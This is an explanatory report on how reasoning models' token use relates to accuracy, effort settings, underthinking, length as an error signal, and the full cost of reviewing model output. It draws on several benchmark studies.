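Suppose someone reads a quarter of a 240-page book on Monday, a third of the rest on Tuesday and half of what is then left on Wednesday. A reasoning model is asked how many pages remain. There are 180 pages left after Monday, 120 after Tuesday and 60 after Wednesday. The ordinary model uses 200 tokens on each day and 400 on checking the result, for a total of 1,000. Two altered versions of the model each answer 60 after 600 tokens.

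| | Total tokens | Pages left, as worked out by token 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 1,000 | 120, after Tuesday |
| Version that stops sooner | 600 | 120, after Tuesday |
| Version that reasons faster | 600 | 60, after Wednesday |

The version that stops sooner works at the ordinary pace and skips the check. The faster version uses 100 tokens on each day and still has 300 left for checking. The two have the same accuracy and use the same number of tokens, so a tester can only distinguish them by cutting off their reasoning before the end. Cutting it off at 600 tokens wouldn't work, because all three versions have reached 60 by then, so the tester needs to try several cutoffs.

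### Real models at equal length

Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, made this comparison on all 198 questions of GPQA Diamond and 500 from MMLU-Pro. They ran each question with and without a setting meant to shorten the reasoning, then compared the two runs after the same number of tokens. They kept the answer from any finished run and forced an answer from any unfinished one. When they swapped in reasoning from a different question, accuracy fell by about 18 points, so the forced answers do depend on the reasoning already done on the question being asked.

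Stating a token limit in the prompt and asking Qwen3-14B for a strategy to match shortened typical traces by 12–17%, but the size of the limit made little difference. On GPQA Diamond, the median trace was about 3,740 tokens long with a limit of 512 and 3,925 with a limit of 16,384. Only 1.9% of runs stayed within the 512-token limit. Researchers could read the limit from the model's internal activations with over 90% accuracy at the end of the prompt, but no better than chance 64 tokens into the reasoning.

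The prompt mostly made the model stop sooner, and at equal length it made no consistent difference to accuracy. The changes on GPQA Diamond ranged from −0.5 to +1.3 points. On MMLU-Pro, accuracy rose by 2.0 points at 512 tokens and fell by 0.9 points at 8,192. Of the eight results, only the 2.0-point gain was clearly different from zero.

A plainer instruction had a larger effect. It read, "Use a very concise reasoning strategy. Prioritize reaching a usable answer quickly." On MMLU-Pro, it cut the median trace from 1,083 tokens to 679 and raised accuracy at 512 tokens from 59.7% to 63.5%. At 2,048 tokens, the gain was 1.0 point, too small to distinguish from zero. In a separate set of runs, the instruction lowered accuracy by 2.1 points at 8,192 tokens and 2.7 points at 16,384, limits by which nearly every run had finished. It made no clear difference on GPQA Diamond.

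The team also tested the effort settings of OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. They let a low- or medium-effort run finish, then cut the high-effort run on the same question at the same length. The lower setting was more accurate in all eight comparisons, by 14.5 to 26.3 percentage points. On MMLU-Pro, for example, gpt-oss-120b was right 75.5% of the time at low effort, compared with 49.2% for the shortened high-effort runs.

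The comparison always takes place when the lower-effort run finishes, and the higher-effort run may still be unfinished, so this is weaker evidence that low effort reasons faster than it appears. Carlon and colleagues therefore also cut every run at 512 tokens and grouped the pairs by which runs had finished by then. The table divides the overall difference in accuracy among these groups, for the concise instruction on MMLU-Pro and for low versus high effort on GPQA Diamond.

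| Finished by 512 tokens | Concise instruction: share of pairs | Points contributed | Low effort: share of pairs | Points contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither run | 61.9% | +2.5 | 22.2% | +3.2 |
| Only the concise or low-effort run | 17.8% | +1.5 | 73.7% | +15.8 |
| Only the ordinary or high-effort run | 1.7% | −0.1 | 0% | 0 |
| Both runs | 18.7% | −0.1 | 4.0% | 0.0 |
| All pairs | | +3.8 | | +19.0 |

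Lower effort mainly makes these models stop sooner. Most of the low-effort lead comes from questions that the low-effort run had finished and the high-effort run had not. Where neither run had finished, the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero in all eight comparisons.

The concise instruction is the study's best evidence of faster reasoning, because most of its gain comes from unfinished runs. Some of that gain may come from the instruction still being in the model's context when it was forced to answer. When the team removed the instruction before the forced answer, the lead among unfinished pairs fell from 4.0 points to 2.7 (uncertainty range 0.6 to 5.0).

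Stopping sooner still helps someone with a deadline. The team measured the accuracy of gpt-oss-120b at four cuts on 490 open-ended mathematics problems, with one run per setting.

| Tokens allowed | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 39.0% | 30.0% | 26.9% |
| 1,024 | 50.4% | 39.6% | 30.6% |
| 2,048 | 59.0% | 53.9% | 41.0% |
| 4,096 | 60.6% | 65.5% | 52.7% |

Low effort was ahead up to 2,048 tokens, but medium effort had overtaken it by 4,096. High effort was still behind at that point but improving quickly, and on the multiple-choice benchmarks it could be more accurate once it finished.

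### Unfinished runs are a selection

Ignoring finished runs avoids giving any setting credit for having stopped, but it compares the settings on different questions. Unfinished runs are mostly on hard questions, and each setting leaves a different set unfinished. Suppose a test has 60 easy questions and 40 hard ones. After 512 tokens, the low-effort runs have finished on all the easy questions, and their forced answers on the hard ones are right 30% of the time. None of the high-effort runs have finished, and their forced answers are right on 60% of the easy questions and 30% of the hard ones, or 48% overall. Among unfinished runs, high effort leads by 48% to 30%, although it does no better on the hard questions and may well do worse on the easy ones.

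This selection effect, which Zhou and colleagues found in charts of accuracy against trace length, is strong here too. On GPQA Diamond, Qwen3-14B's forced answers were right in 42% of unfinished runs at 512 tokens but only 30% at 8,192, while accuracy over all runs rose from 42% to 59%. Using only pairs in which both runs are unfinished compares the two settings on the same questions, but the result then applies only to questions that neither setting finishes quickly.

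A tester can also mistake an unfinished run for one that avoided an error. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) describes a task about getting to a car wash, in which a model that recommends walking has overlooked the need to bring the car. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, reasoning seemed to make the wrong answer less common. But of the 35 reasoning runs that did not commit to an answer, 31 had run out of tokens while still reasoning. With 4,096 tokens, every run finished and the apparent benefit disappeared.

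Carlon and colleagues want testers to report four quantities separately:

- the share of runs that have finished with the right answer by the deadline
- accuracy at the deadline when unfinished runs must give a forced answer
- the difference in accuracy between paired runs that are both unfinished
- the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer

With the concise instruction, the share of runs that had finished correctly by 512 tokens rose from 18.2% to 31.9%. This 13.7-point rise is much larger than the 3.8-point change in overall accuracy because many runs without the instruction already gave the right answer when forced to answer.

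Finishing early has a drawback. When gpt-oss-120b gave a wrong final answer at low effort, it gave the correct option a probability below one in 10,000 more than 99% of the time. Its high-effort runs, cut off at the same length, did this in only 12–15% of their wrong answers. A program that weights answers by their probability would therefore be less able to discount a wrong answer from a finished run.

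### Underthinking

Stopping sooner is a fault if the model hasn't reached the answer yet. The term "underthinking" covers both this failure and abandoning a promising line of reasoning before it leads anywhere. A model that repeatedly abandons promising lines may write a very long trace.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, studied how often QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1 changed their approach while reasoning. They divided each trace wherever the model changed its approach, often with the word "alternatively". Wrong answers took, on average, more than three times as many tokens as right ones and had more than five times as many changes of approach.

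Hard problems could produce this pattern without any underthinking, because a model that doesn't understand a problem will try one approach after another. The team therefore gave two other models the correct answer and had them judge whether each abandoned line of reasoning could lead to it. They judged that over 70% of wrong responses contained at least one line that could. This figure may be too high, because in a validation test the judges approved about 18% of lines that had led to wrong answers. If such errors were independent, a response with ten dead ends would have an 87% chance of containing at least one approved line.

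From these judgments the team calculated a score for each wrong response:

underthinking score = 1 − (tokens up to the end of the first promising line / all tokens)

In one response of 7,681 tokens, the first promising line of reasoning ended at token 411, so the score is 1 − 411/7,681, or 0.946. A response with no promising line scores 0. Because the average covers only wrong responses, a more accurate model can score worse than a less accurate one. On the hardest problems in MATH-500, DeepSeek-R1 solved more than QwQ (92.5% versus 84.3%) but had a worse score (0.654 versus 0.582).

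The best evidence that switching between lines of reasoning does harm is that discouraging it improves accuracy. Wang and colleagues cut the odds of words such as "alternatively" about twentyfold during the first 600 tokens of each line. QwQ's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 38.3% to 44.1%, averaged over 32 runs per problem. QwQ gained only 1.5 points on GPQA Diamond and 0.6 on the hardest MATH-500 problems, and DeepSeek-R1 gained 1.0 point on AIME. Premature switching evidently caused some of QwQ's errors on AIME, but it explains few of the errors elsewhere. *SteadyThought* (2026) proposes training a model to prefer completing a promising line over switching.

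### Reasoning cut off midway

A tight token limit can force a model to underthink. Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Chains*, measured how many tokens four models normally used, then limited them to between 10% and 70% of that. On AIME problems, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 17% with half its usual reasoning tokens and 53% when told to answer without reasoning. Gemini 3 Flash scored 17% with a tenth of its usual reasoning tokens and 67% without reasoning. Grok 4.1 was much less affected, scoring 83% with a tenth of its usual reasoning tokens.

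Su and colleagues suggest that incomplete reasoning misleads a model, for instance by introducing quantities it never works out. A simpler explanation is that many limited runs ended before giving an answer and were counted as wrong. Both GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek scored 0% at the tightest limit. The comparison also isn't at equal length, because each limit was a percentage of the model's usual length for that way of answering. The scores appear to come from only 30 problems, since they all match multiples of 1/30.

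Carlon and colleagues' data favour the simpler explanation. On GPQA Diamond, 99% of Qwen3-14B's runs were unfinished after 512 tokens, yet its accuracy at that point was 42%, compared with 37% without reasoning. All five models in that part of the study were more accurate with 512 tokens of reasoning than with none, on both benchmarks. The questions were multiple-choice, though, and a partial solution may be less useful when the answer is a number. Under either explanation, turning off DeepSeek-V3.2's reasoning may be better than cutting it short with a hard limit.

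### Stopping too soon at low effort

Low effort settings can also make a model stop too soon. Anthropic warns that in long agent prompts, Claude Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip searches or checks, or to stop early, at low effort. According to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, the setting also affects how many files the model reads and how far it gets through a task before consulting the user. A model that uses fewer tokens may therefore have done less of the job.

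On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default effort in Claude Code, its programming tool, from high to medium because long thinking could make the interface appear frozen. It later called the change a mistake. Users complained about quality for six weeks, but InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) lists three overlapping causes, so the complaints don't show how much harm the lower effort did alone. Another cause was an instruction limiting the model to 25 words between tool calls. The trade publication LeadDev reports that this instruction measurably reduced code quality. Anthropic withdrew it after four days.

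Automatic stopping rules make similar mistakes. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* examined cases in which a rule would have ended a trace on a wrong answer. The full trace went on to reach the right answer in 42.4% of these cases for rules based on the model's confidence, and in 54.8% for rules that stop when the same answer recurs.

In *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 without reasoning answered 97.4% of simple questions correctly but only 32.1% of the harder problems meant to expose underthinking. A tester who used only the simple questions could wrongly conclude that the model didn't need to reason.

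### What a fair comparison requires

Unequal token limits can distort comparisons between models trained to write less and other models. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained small models to shorten their outputs by a factor of 1.8 to 4.2, in most cases with little loss of accuracy. They report that their version of Qwen3-8B scored 62.7% on four mathematics tests, against 54.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with outputs of similar length. But Gemini averaged 2,020 tokens on AIME and solved only 10% of the problems, and two other large models averaged exactly 2,048 tokens and solved none. A limit of 2,048 tokens had probably cut off most of these runs, whereas the small model could write up to 8,192, so the result doesn't show that the small model reasons faster than Gemini.

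Tests by Zeng and colleagues also show that two methods can produce similar average lengths but very different scores. Qwen3-0.6B normally averaged 5,890 tokens and scored 40.7%. After their training, it averaged 2,023 tokens and scored 42.3%. With the early-stopping method DEER, it averaged 1,891 tokens but scored 16.0%.

A fair test of two effort settings, or of a model before and after shortening, should meet these conditions:

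1. Both versions answer the same questions, including hard ones, several times each.
2. Both have the same token limit, high enough for nearly all runs to finish, and the tester reports how many runs reach it.
3. The tester compares them at several lengths, with forced answers from every unfinished run.
4. The token count includes the reply and any tool calls, because Nguyen and colleagues found that a model can continue its reasoning in the reply.

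Outside researchers can't stop a hidden reasoning trace partway and force an answer, but they can let each run finish and record its length and whether its answer was correct. They can then calculate the share of runs that had finished correctly by any given length.

Two models set to the same effort level aren't necessarily comparable. Anthropic warns that a given level produces a different amount of thinking in Claude Sonnet 5.5 than in Claude Sonnet 5. The default level can also change between models. Claude Opus 5.5 defaults to medium effort, while Opus 5 defaulted to high, so a customer who switches models without choosing a setting also changes the effort level.

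A few questions can account for a drop in a model's average token count, even when the question set stays the same. Suppose a model uses 1,000 tokens on each of 90 easy questions and 20,000 on each of 10 hard ones, an average of 2,900. A new version uses the same number of tokens on the easy questions but cuts off its reasoning on the hard ones at 5,000, so the average falls to 1,400. If the old version rarely solved the hard questions, accuracy barely changes and the new version looks twice as efficient, even though it doesn't reason faster on any question.

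## What the length of reasoning says about reliability

A user who can't check an answer can usually still see how many tokens it took, because the bill lists the count. On most benchmarks, wrong answers take more tokens on average than right ones, so an answer that took unusually many tokens may deserve a second look. But hard questions take more tokens and also produce more mistakes, so a long trace may be better evidence that the question was hard than that the answer is wrong.

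### Right and wrong answers to research problems

Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, tested models on HorizonMath, a set of 113 mathematical problems whose answers a program can check. Ten have known solutions, and the other 103 were unsolved when the team chose them. With rare exceptions, each model tried each problem once.

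| Model | Problems solved | Average tokens when right | Average tokens when wrong | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 | 2 | 18,200 | 62,100 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3 | 24,700 | 63,000 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Max | 13 | 18,400 | 39,900 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 43,800 | 82,400 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 16,300 | 23,100 | 1.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 43,500 | 59,200 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 8 | 30,100 | 40,300 | 1.3 |

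Wrong answers were longer on average than right ones for all seven models, but the averages for right answers come from very few runs, and Kimi's comes from just one.

In the open models' traces, planning and checking generally took up a larger share of the tokens when the answer was right, and exploring new approaches took up a larger share when it was wrong. For example, GLM 5.1 solved one of the ten calibration problems in 13,776 tokens and failed another of similar difficulty after 53,593. The failed trace had more exploration and errors and less checking.

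For GLM, everything except working along a chosen path, such as planning and checking, made up 80% of the reasoning in right answers and 67% in wrong ones. For Kimi, the shares were 80% and 41%. But a failed run may still contain plenty of planning and checking if its trace is much longer. Applied to the two GLM traces, these shares would give about 11,000 tokens of such reasoning for the success and 36,000 for the failure.

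### Hard questions or trouble on the same question

Wrong answers could be longer for two reasons. A model may use more tokens on harder questions and also get them wrong more often. Or it may write more when it is going wrong, which would make its wrong attempts longer than its right ones even on the same question. An average over many questions can't separate these explanations. In this invented example, a model tries two problems 100 times each.

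| | Right | Wrong | Average tokens when right | Average tokens when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | 90 | 10 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Hard problem | 30 | 70 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Both together | 120 | 80 | 4,000 | 9,000 |

Right and wrong answers to the same problem are equally long. Across both problems, however, wrong answers are on average more than twice as long as right ones, because most wrong answers come from the hard problem and most right answers come from the easy one.

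The combined figures are still useful to someone with a single answer to an unfamiliar question. If the answer took 10,000 tokens, the question was probably the hard one, and the answer has a 70% chance of being wrong. But the figures don't help someone choose among several answers to the same question, because picking the shortest would be no better than picking at random. Making the model write less also wouldn't prevent any mistakes.

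We can partly test the difficulty explanation with the HorizonMath data. Five of the seven models solved only problems from the ten with known solutions, so we can compare their right and wrong answers within those ten.

| Model | Average tokens when right | Average when wrong, ten known problems | Average when wrong, all problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24,700 | 79,100 | 63,000 |
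| GLM 5.1 | 18,200 | 65,600 | 62,100 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 43,500 | 60,900 | 59,200 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16,300 | 31,300 | 23,100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43,800 | 101,700 | 82,400 |

Leaving out the unsolved problems widened the gap for all five models, though it should have narrowed the gap if difficulty as mathematicians judge it were the explanation. Three of the models produced fewer tokens on harder problems. Claude's failed runs averaged 101,700 tokens on the known problems and 73,900 on those whose solution would be a major breakthrough. The team's simplest interpretation is that models abandon individual approaches sooner when a problem is very hard.

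This weakens the difficulty explanation but doesn't rule it out. The ten known problems still differ from one another, and a model may have solved the ones that were easiest for it. With only one attempt per problem, nobody can compare right and wrong answers to the same problem.

### Holding the question fixed

The most direct test would run a model many times on each question and compare the lengths of its right and wrong answers to that question. In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) also held the question fixed, but they took single traces from five open models, cut each at every tenth of its length and forced an answer at each cut.

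Accuracy on GPQA Diamond rose from 31–42% with no reasoning to 49–73% with the full trace, depending on the model. Among full traces, however, shorter ones were more accurate, probably because the hardest questions get the longest traces. This comparison doesn't control for difficulty.

Length alone didn't produce the improvement. Across the study's two benchmarks, the real traces raised accuracy by 18 to 33 points. The same traces with their tokens shuffled raised it by 0 to 11 points, and the same number of random tokens changed it by −4 to +4.

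In 7–11% of cases on GPQA Diamond, the model began with the right answer and ended with a wrong one. The probability it assigned to its answer rose as the trace went on, whether that answer was right or wrong. A long trace can therefore end in a wrong answer to which the model assigns a high probability.

Ballon and colleagues also took partial traces at points where a model would have answered wrongly and gave them to another, usually stronger, model. When the second model could continue the reasoning on GPQA Diamond, it answered correctly in 43–68% of cases after receiving the first fifth of the trace, but in only 26–50% after receiving the first four-fifths. This suggests that a long stretch of mistaken reasoning is hard to abandon. But the questions that the first model still gets wrong after four-fifths of its trace are probably also harder, which may explain some of the decline.

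### Length as an uncertainty signal

Other researchers study how well length predicts mistakes, regardless of why it does. They usually measure this with the AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer is longer than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. If three right answers took 1,000, 2,000 and 6,000 tokens and two wrong ones took 4,000 and 8,000, the wrong answer is longer in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

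*Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (Devic, Peale and colleagues, 2025) tested six reasoning models on ten sets of questions. For one model, OpenThinker2-32B, length predicted mistakes with an average AUROC of 0.73, ranging from 0.62 on the graduate-level questions of SuperGPQA to 0.81 on the trivia questions of TriviaQA. Across the models, length predicted mistakes about as well as asking the model how confident it was. Adding the two together gave a better predictor than either alone, including in 110 of 120 tests on the larger models.

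These figures don't show that a model writes more when it gets a particular question wrong. For the invented pair of problems, the AUROC is 0.81 when we combine them, the same as the best result for OpenThinker2-32B. Within each problem it is 0.5, which is no better than chance.

Devic and colleagues tried to control for difficulty by grouping 10,000 mathematics questions by the difficulty level GPT-4o had assigned them. Within each level, the length of the reasoning still predicted mistakes better than chance. This is evidence that difficulty doesn't fully explain the link between length and mistakes, but questions at the same level can still differ in how hard they are for the model being tested.

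The training method may also cause the link. GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning for reasoning models, divides the penalty for a wrong answer by the answer's length, which can encourage long wrong answers. The team trained a small model with and without this division. The average AUROC was 0.59 in both cases, compared with 0.56 before training, so the division wasn't responsible for the link, though the link was very weak in this model.

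The wording of a trace may provide information about reliability that its length doesn't. Long traces have more words such as "maybe" and "wait", which tend to appear where the model could easily have continued in a different direction. For OpenThinker2-32B, the count of the single most predictive word in each set of questions, most often "maybe", predicted mistakes almost as well as total length. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) found that, after adjusting for the question and the length of the trace, wrong answers still had more hedging words on visual puzzles and more repetition on another task.

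How well the length of a reasoning trace predicts correctness varies a great deal between benchmarks and models. *U-Space* (2026) found that the median wrong trace was 1.3 to 4.8 times as long as the median right one on four benchmarks, but the two groups overlapped so much that length was a poor guide to whether any single answer was right. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) found a slight link between longer traces and higher scores. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.50 on the quarter of cases with its shortest traces and 0.58 on the quarter with its longest. The task was to extract causes and effects from a text, so a longer trace may mean that the model covered more of it.

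Researchers also disagree about why length is informative. Devic and colleagues attribute it to reasoning training, since length was much less informative in the models they started from. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared Qwen3 models with their reasoning turned on and off, which keeps the training identical. On open-ended mathematics, length was equally informative in both modes. The study's strongest result, which included an AUROC of 0.965 on one benchmark, came from a model with no reasoning training. Althoubi suggests that the form of the answer, open-ended or multiple-choice, explains the disagreement. Both studies used only open models, so neither shows how informative length is for the leading closed models. The models Devic and colleagues used were also all derived from Qwen2.5.

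### Length and the size of the problem

The clearest evidence that reasoning gets longer as problems get harder comes from problems whose size researchers can control. In *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) gave five DeepSeek models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters four simple tasks: adding a list of numbers, deciding whether brackets matched, deciding whether a string had an even or odd number of ones, and finding the item at a given position in a list. Problem size *n*, such as how many numbers to add, ranged from 2 to 500.

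Among correct answers, length grew roughly as a power of the problem's size:

average tokens ≈ *A* × *n*^*α*

For finding an item in a list, *α* was between 0.52 and 0.57, so doubling the list made the answer about 1.45 times as long. The measurements included only correct answers, so mistakes can't have caused this growth.

The chance of success fell as problems got larger:

chance of success = floor + (start − floor) × *e*^(−*n*/*ν*)

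Here *start* is the chance for the smallest problems, *floor* is the chance for very large ones, and *ν* is the size at which about 37% of the difference between them remains. For addition, *ν* was 26 numbers for the smallest model and 364 for the largest. Because larger problems produced both longer answers and more failures, combining problems of different sizes would link length to failure even if wrong answers were no longer than right ones at any given size.

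Larger models solved larger problems, but with diminishing returns. On addition, doubling the number of parameters multiplied *ν* by about 1.6. The larger models' correct answers weren't consistently shorter, however, so the team found little evidence that these models use tokens more efficiently.

These are old models from one family, built on different base models with different tokenizers, and the tasks are far simpler than those people use reasoning models for. The HorizonMath results also suggest that reasoning gets longer with difficulty while a model can still make progress, but may get shorter when a problem is far beyond the model's ability.

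The time people take to solve a problem measures its difficulty independently of any model. In 2025, De Varda and colleagues compared people's reaction times with the length of models' traces across a range of reasoning tasks and concluded that the effort of thinking was similar for both. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, found further agreement on problems that ask for the best explanation of a set of facts. People and models also tended to make similar mistakes.

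*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that changing the effort setting of two gpt-oss models didn't change how well their token counts matched human effort. The match therefore probably depends on which problems take more tokens than others, not on how much the model writes overall. The study describes token counts as a coarse measure of computation and tested only one family of models. Other researchers have disputed what the match means, partly because a trace may not show what the model computed. De Varda and colleagues replied that a trace doesn't have to show this for its length to match the effort of human thinking.

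This agreement makes it more plausible that token counts measure difficulty. But both people and models can take a long time over a problem and still get it right.

### High scores and inconsistent answers

Reliability also depends on whether a model gets the same kind of question right every time. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested this with 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four closely related versions. Each family started from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries.

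The five best of the 18 models answered 96–98% of questions correctly on a single try. They passed every family of related questions when one success was enough, but only 86% of families on average when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and related versions. Individual models ranged from 80.5% to 92.4% on this stricter measure. A test report could therefore list a model as cheap to run and 97% accurate even though it fails to answer consistently on about one in seven families of simple questions.

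Requiring a model to succeed repeatedly lowers any imperfect score. A model with an independent 97% chance of being right on each try gets four out of four right 89% of the time. If a job has 20 steps, each with the same chance of success, the model completes them all only 54% of the time.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. There is no particular reason to expect a longer trace when a model misreads a picture, so a rule that flags long traces would probably miss many of these mistakes.

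Majority voting over repeated tries works best when a model's mistakes differ from one try to the next. Althoubi tested whether they do by calculating, for each problem, the probability that two randomly chosen wrong answers were the same. For example, if a model's wrong answers to a problem are 12, 12, 12, 15 and 15, then 8 of the 20 ordered pairs match, so the probability is 0.4.

| Model and benchmark | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
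|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-32B, MATH-500 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-8B, GPQA Diamond | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-32B, GPQA Diamond | 0.61 | 0.74 |

Reasoning made wrong answers more alike in all ten comparisons. The difference remained in the nine comparisons that could be limited to problems on which both modes made at least two mistakes, so it wasn't just because reasoning leaves the harder problems unsolved. Similar wrong answers make majority voting less effective, but reasoning also made mistakes less common, which roughly offset this harm. Still, when a reasoning model does make a mistake, asking it again is more likely to produce the same one.

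Althoubi tried seven ways of giving more weight to answers with stronger signs of confidence. Across 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark, none reliably beat a plain majority vote. A vote compares answers to the same question, so a signal that mainly identifies hard questions is little help. The test covered confidence signals in general, not only length, but it shows that a signal can have a high AUROC without helping to choose between answers.

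### Flagging answers and certifying them

The length of a model's reasoning can help a reviewer decide which answers to check first. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and a reviewer checks the 200 with the longest reasoning.

| | Answers | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 200 | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| Remaining 800 | 800 | 40 | 5% |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

These invented figures correspond to an AUROC of about 0.8, near the upper end of the results for OpenThinker2-32B. The reviewer checks a fifth of the answers and sees 60% of the mistakes, compared with 20% for a random fifth. This works even if length only indicates which questions are hard, since mistakes are most likely on those. It also works with closed models, because it needs only the token count.

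The reviewer has to set a separate threshold for each model, effort setting and type of task. On HorizonMath, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 23,100 tokens when it was wrong and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 43,800 when it was right. A single threshold between the two would pass a typical mistake by Gemini and flag a typical success by Claude. Lowering the effort setting would also reduce the number of flags without making the answers more reliable. Even with everything else fixed, reasoning length can vary several-fold between runs of the same query, so a length just above or below the threshold is weak evidence of whether the answer is reliable.

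The contents of a trace may be a better signal of reliability than its length. *SELFDOUBT*, which describes length as an inconsistent signal across models, compares how much doubt a trace expresses with how much explicit checking it contains. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) tracks the model's uncertainty about its next token through a trace and finds that this profile strongly predicts whether answers in mathematics and logic are correct. But providers of closed models often withhold both the readable text needed to compare doubt with checking and the token probabilities needed for the uncertainty profile.

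A short trace doesn't guarantee that an answer is correct. In the invented batch, the reviewer never sees 800 of the answers, and 40 of those are wrong. That 5% error rate may be far too high for drug doses. Guessing also takes very few tokens. In one HorizonMath trace, DeepSeek V4 Pro tried several formulas for the volume of a knot, wrote "I need to accept that I cannot find it" and then submitted a formula that it called a guess. A reader couldn't use the token count to tell that guess from a derivation of the same length.

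## The cost of checking a model's work

The price of an answer covers only the cost of generating it. If someone has to check the answer before using it, that takes time and money too, and so does redoing the work when the answer is wrong. The time and money that people or monitoring systems spend on checking is the oversight burden. The full cost of a usable answer is

full cost = generation + review + rework + expected loss from missed errors

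The expected cost of rework is the chance that the reviewer rejects the answer, multiplied by the cost of doing the job again. The expected loss is the chance that a wrong answer gets past the reviewer, multiplied by the harm it does.

### The price of reading a trace

A reviewer who reads 250 words a minute needs 6 minutes to read one of Model A's 2,000-token traces, which are about 1,500 words long, and 36 minutes to read one of Model C's 12,000-token traces. If the reviewer's time costs $60 an hour, reading a trace costs $6 for A and $36 for C, while generating it costs 2 cents and 12 cents. Model B is no more accurate than A, but the extra 8,000 tokens in each of its traces cost 8 cents to generate and $24 to read. The reading costs are low estimates of the cost of checking, because checking a derivation takes longer than reading it.

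Reading the trace is worthwhile only if it catches enough mistakes. Suppose a reviewer who reads the whole trace catches 80% of wrong answers, and one who spends a minute looking only at the answer catches 50%. Neither rejects a right answer. Redoing a problem costs $30, and a missed error does $100 of harm.

| Cost per problem | A, trace read | C, trace read | A, answer only | C, answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
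| Generation | $0.02 | $0.12 | $0.02 | $0.12 |
| Review | $6.00 | $36.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Rework | $4.80 | $2.40 | $3.00 | $1.50 |
| Missed errors | $4.00 | $2.00 | $10.00 | $5.00 |
| Full cost | $14.82 | $40.52 | $14.02 | $7.62 |

C is the more expensive model if the reviewer reads the traces, but the cheaper one if the reviewer reads only the answers. If a missed error does $5,000 of harm instead of $100, the cheapest option is to use C and read every trace, at about $139 per problem, followed by using A and reading its traces, at about $211. Generation is a tiny part of the total cost in every case. A reviewer could also treat length as a sign of likely mistakes and read only the longest traces, at an intermediate cost.

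### Review and rework in GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) estimated these costs for professional work. GDPval is OpenAI's benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations. Experienced professionals based the tasks on their own work, and the results are usually files, such as reports, spreadsheets or slides. On the 220 tasks in the cost analysis, an expert working alone took an average of 404 minutes per task, which cost $361. Reviewing a model's result took an expert 109 minutes and cost $86.

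In one scenario the expert tries the model once, reviews the result and does the whole task personally if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is

*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*

where *M* is the model's time, *R* the review time, *H* the expert's time for the whole task and *w* the win rate, which is how often graders preferred the model's result to a human expert's. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and had a win rate of 39%, so the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. That is 1.12 times as fast as the expert alone. Patwardhan and colleagues also calculated the speed-up for an expert who keeps trying the model until a result is good enough.

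| Model | Win rate | Speed-up, generation only | Speed-up, one try | Speed-up, repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

Counting review and rework reverses the ranking of the models by both speed and cost. GPT-4o looked fastest when only generation time was counted, but using it would have slowed the expert down. Trying a model once saves time only if its win rate is higher than (*M* + *R*) / *H*, where *M* is the model's generation time, *R* is the expert's review time, and *H* is the time the expert needs to do the task alone. With GPT-5's generation time, this threshold is about 28%.

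Using GPT-5 with one try costs about $307 per task, of which 76 cents is for generation. Each percentage point added to the win rate saves $3.61 of rework, so doubling the spending on generation would pay for itself if it raised the win rate by about a fifth of a point. Patwardhan and colleagues found that o3 and GPT-5 produced better work at higher reasoning effort. The graders judged the finished work, so longer reasoning didn't give them more to read.

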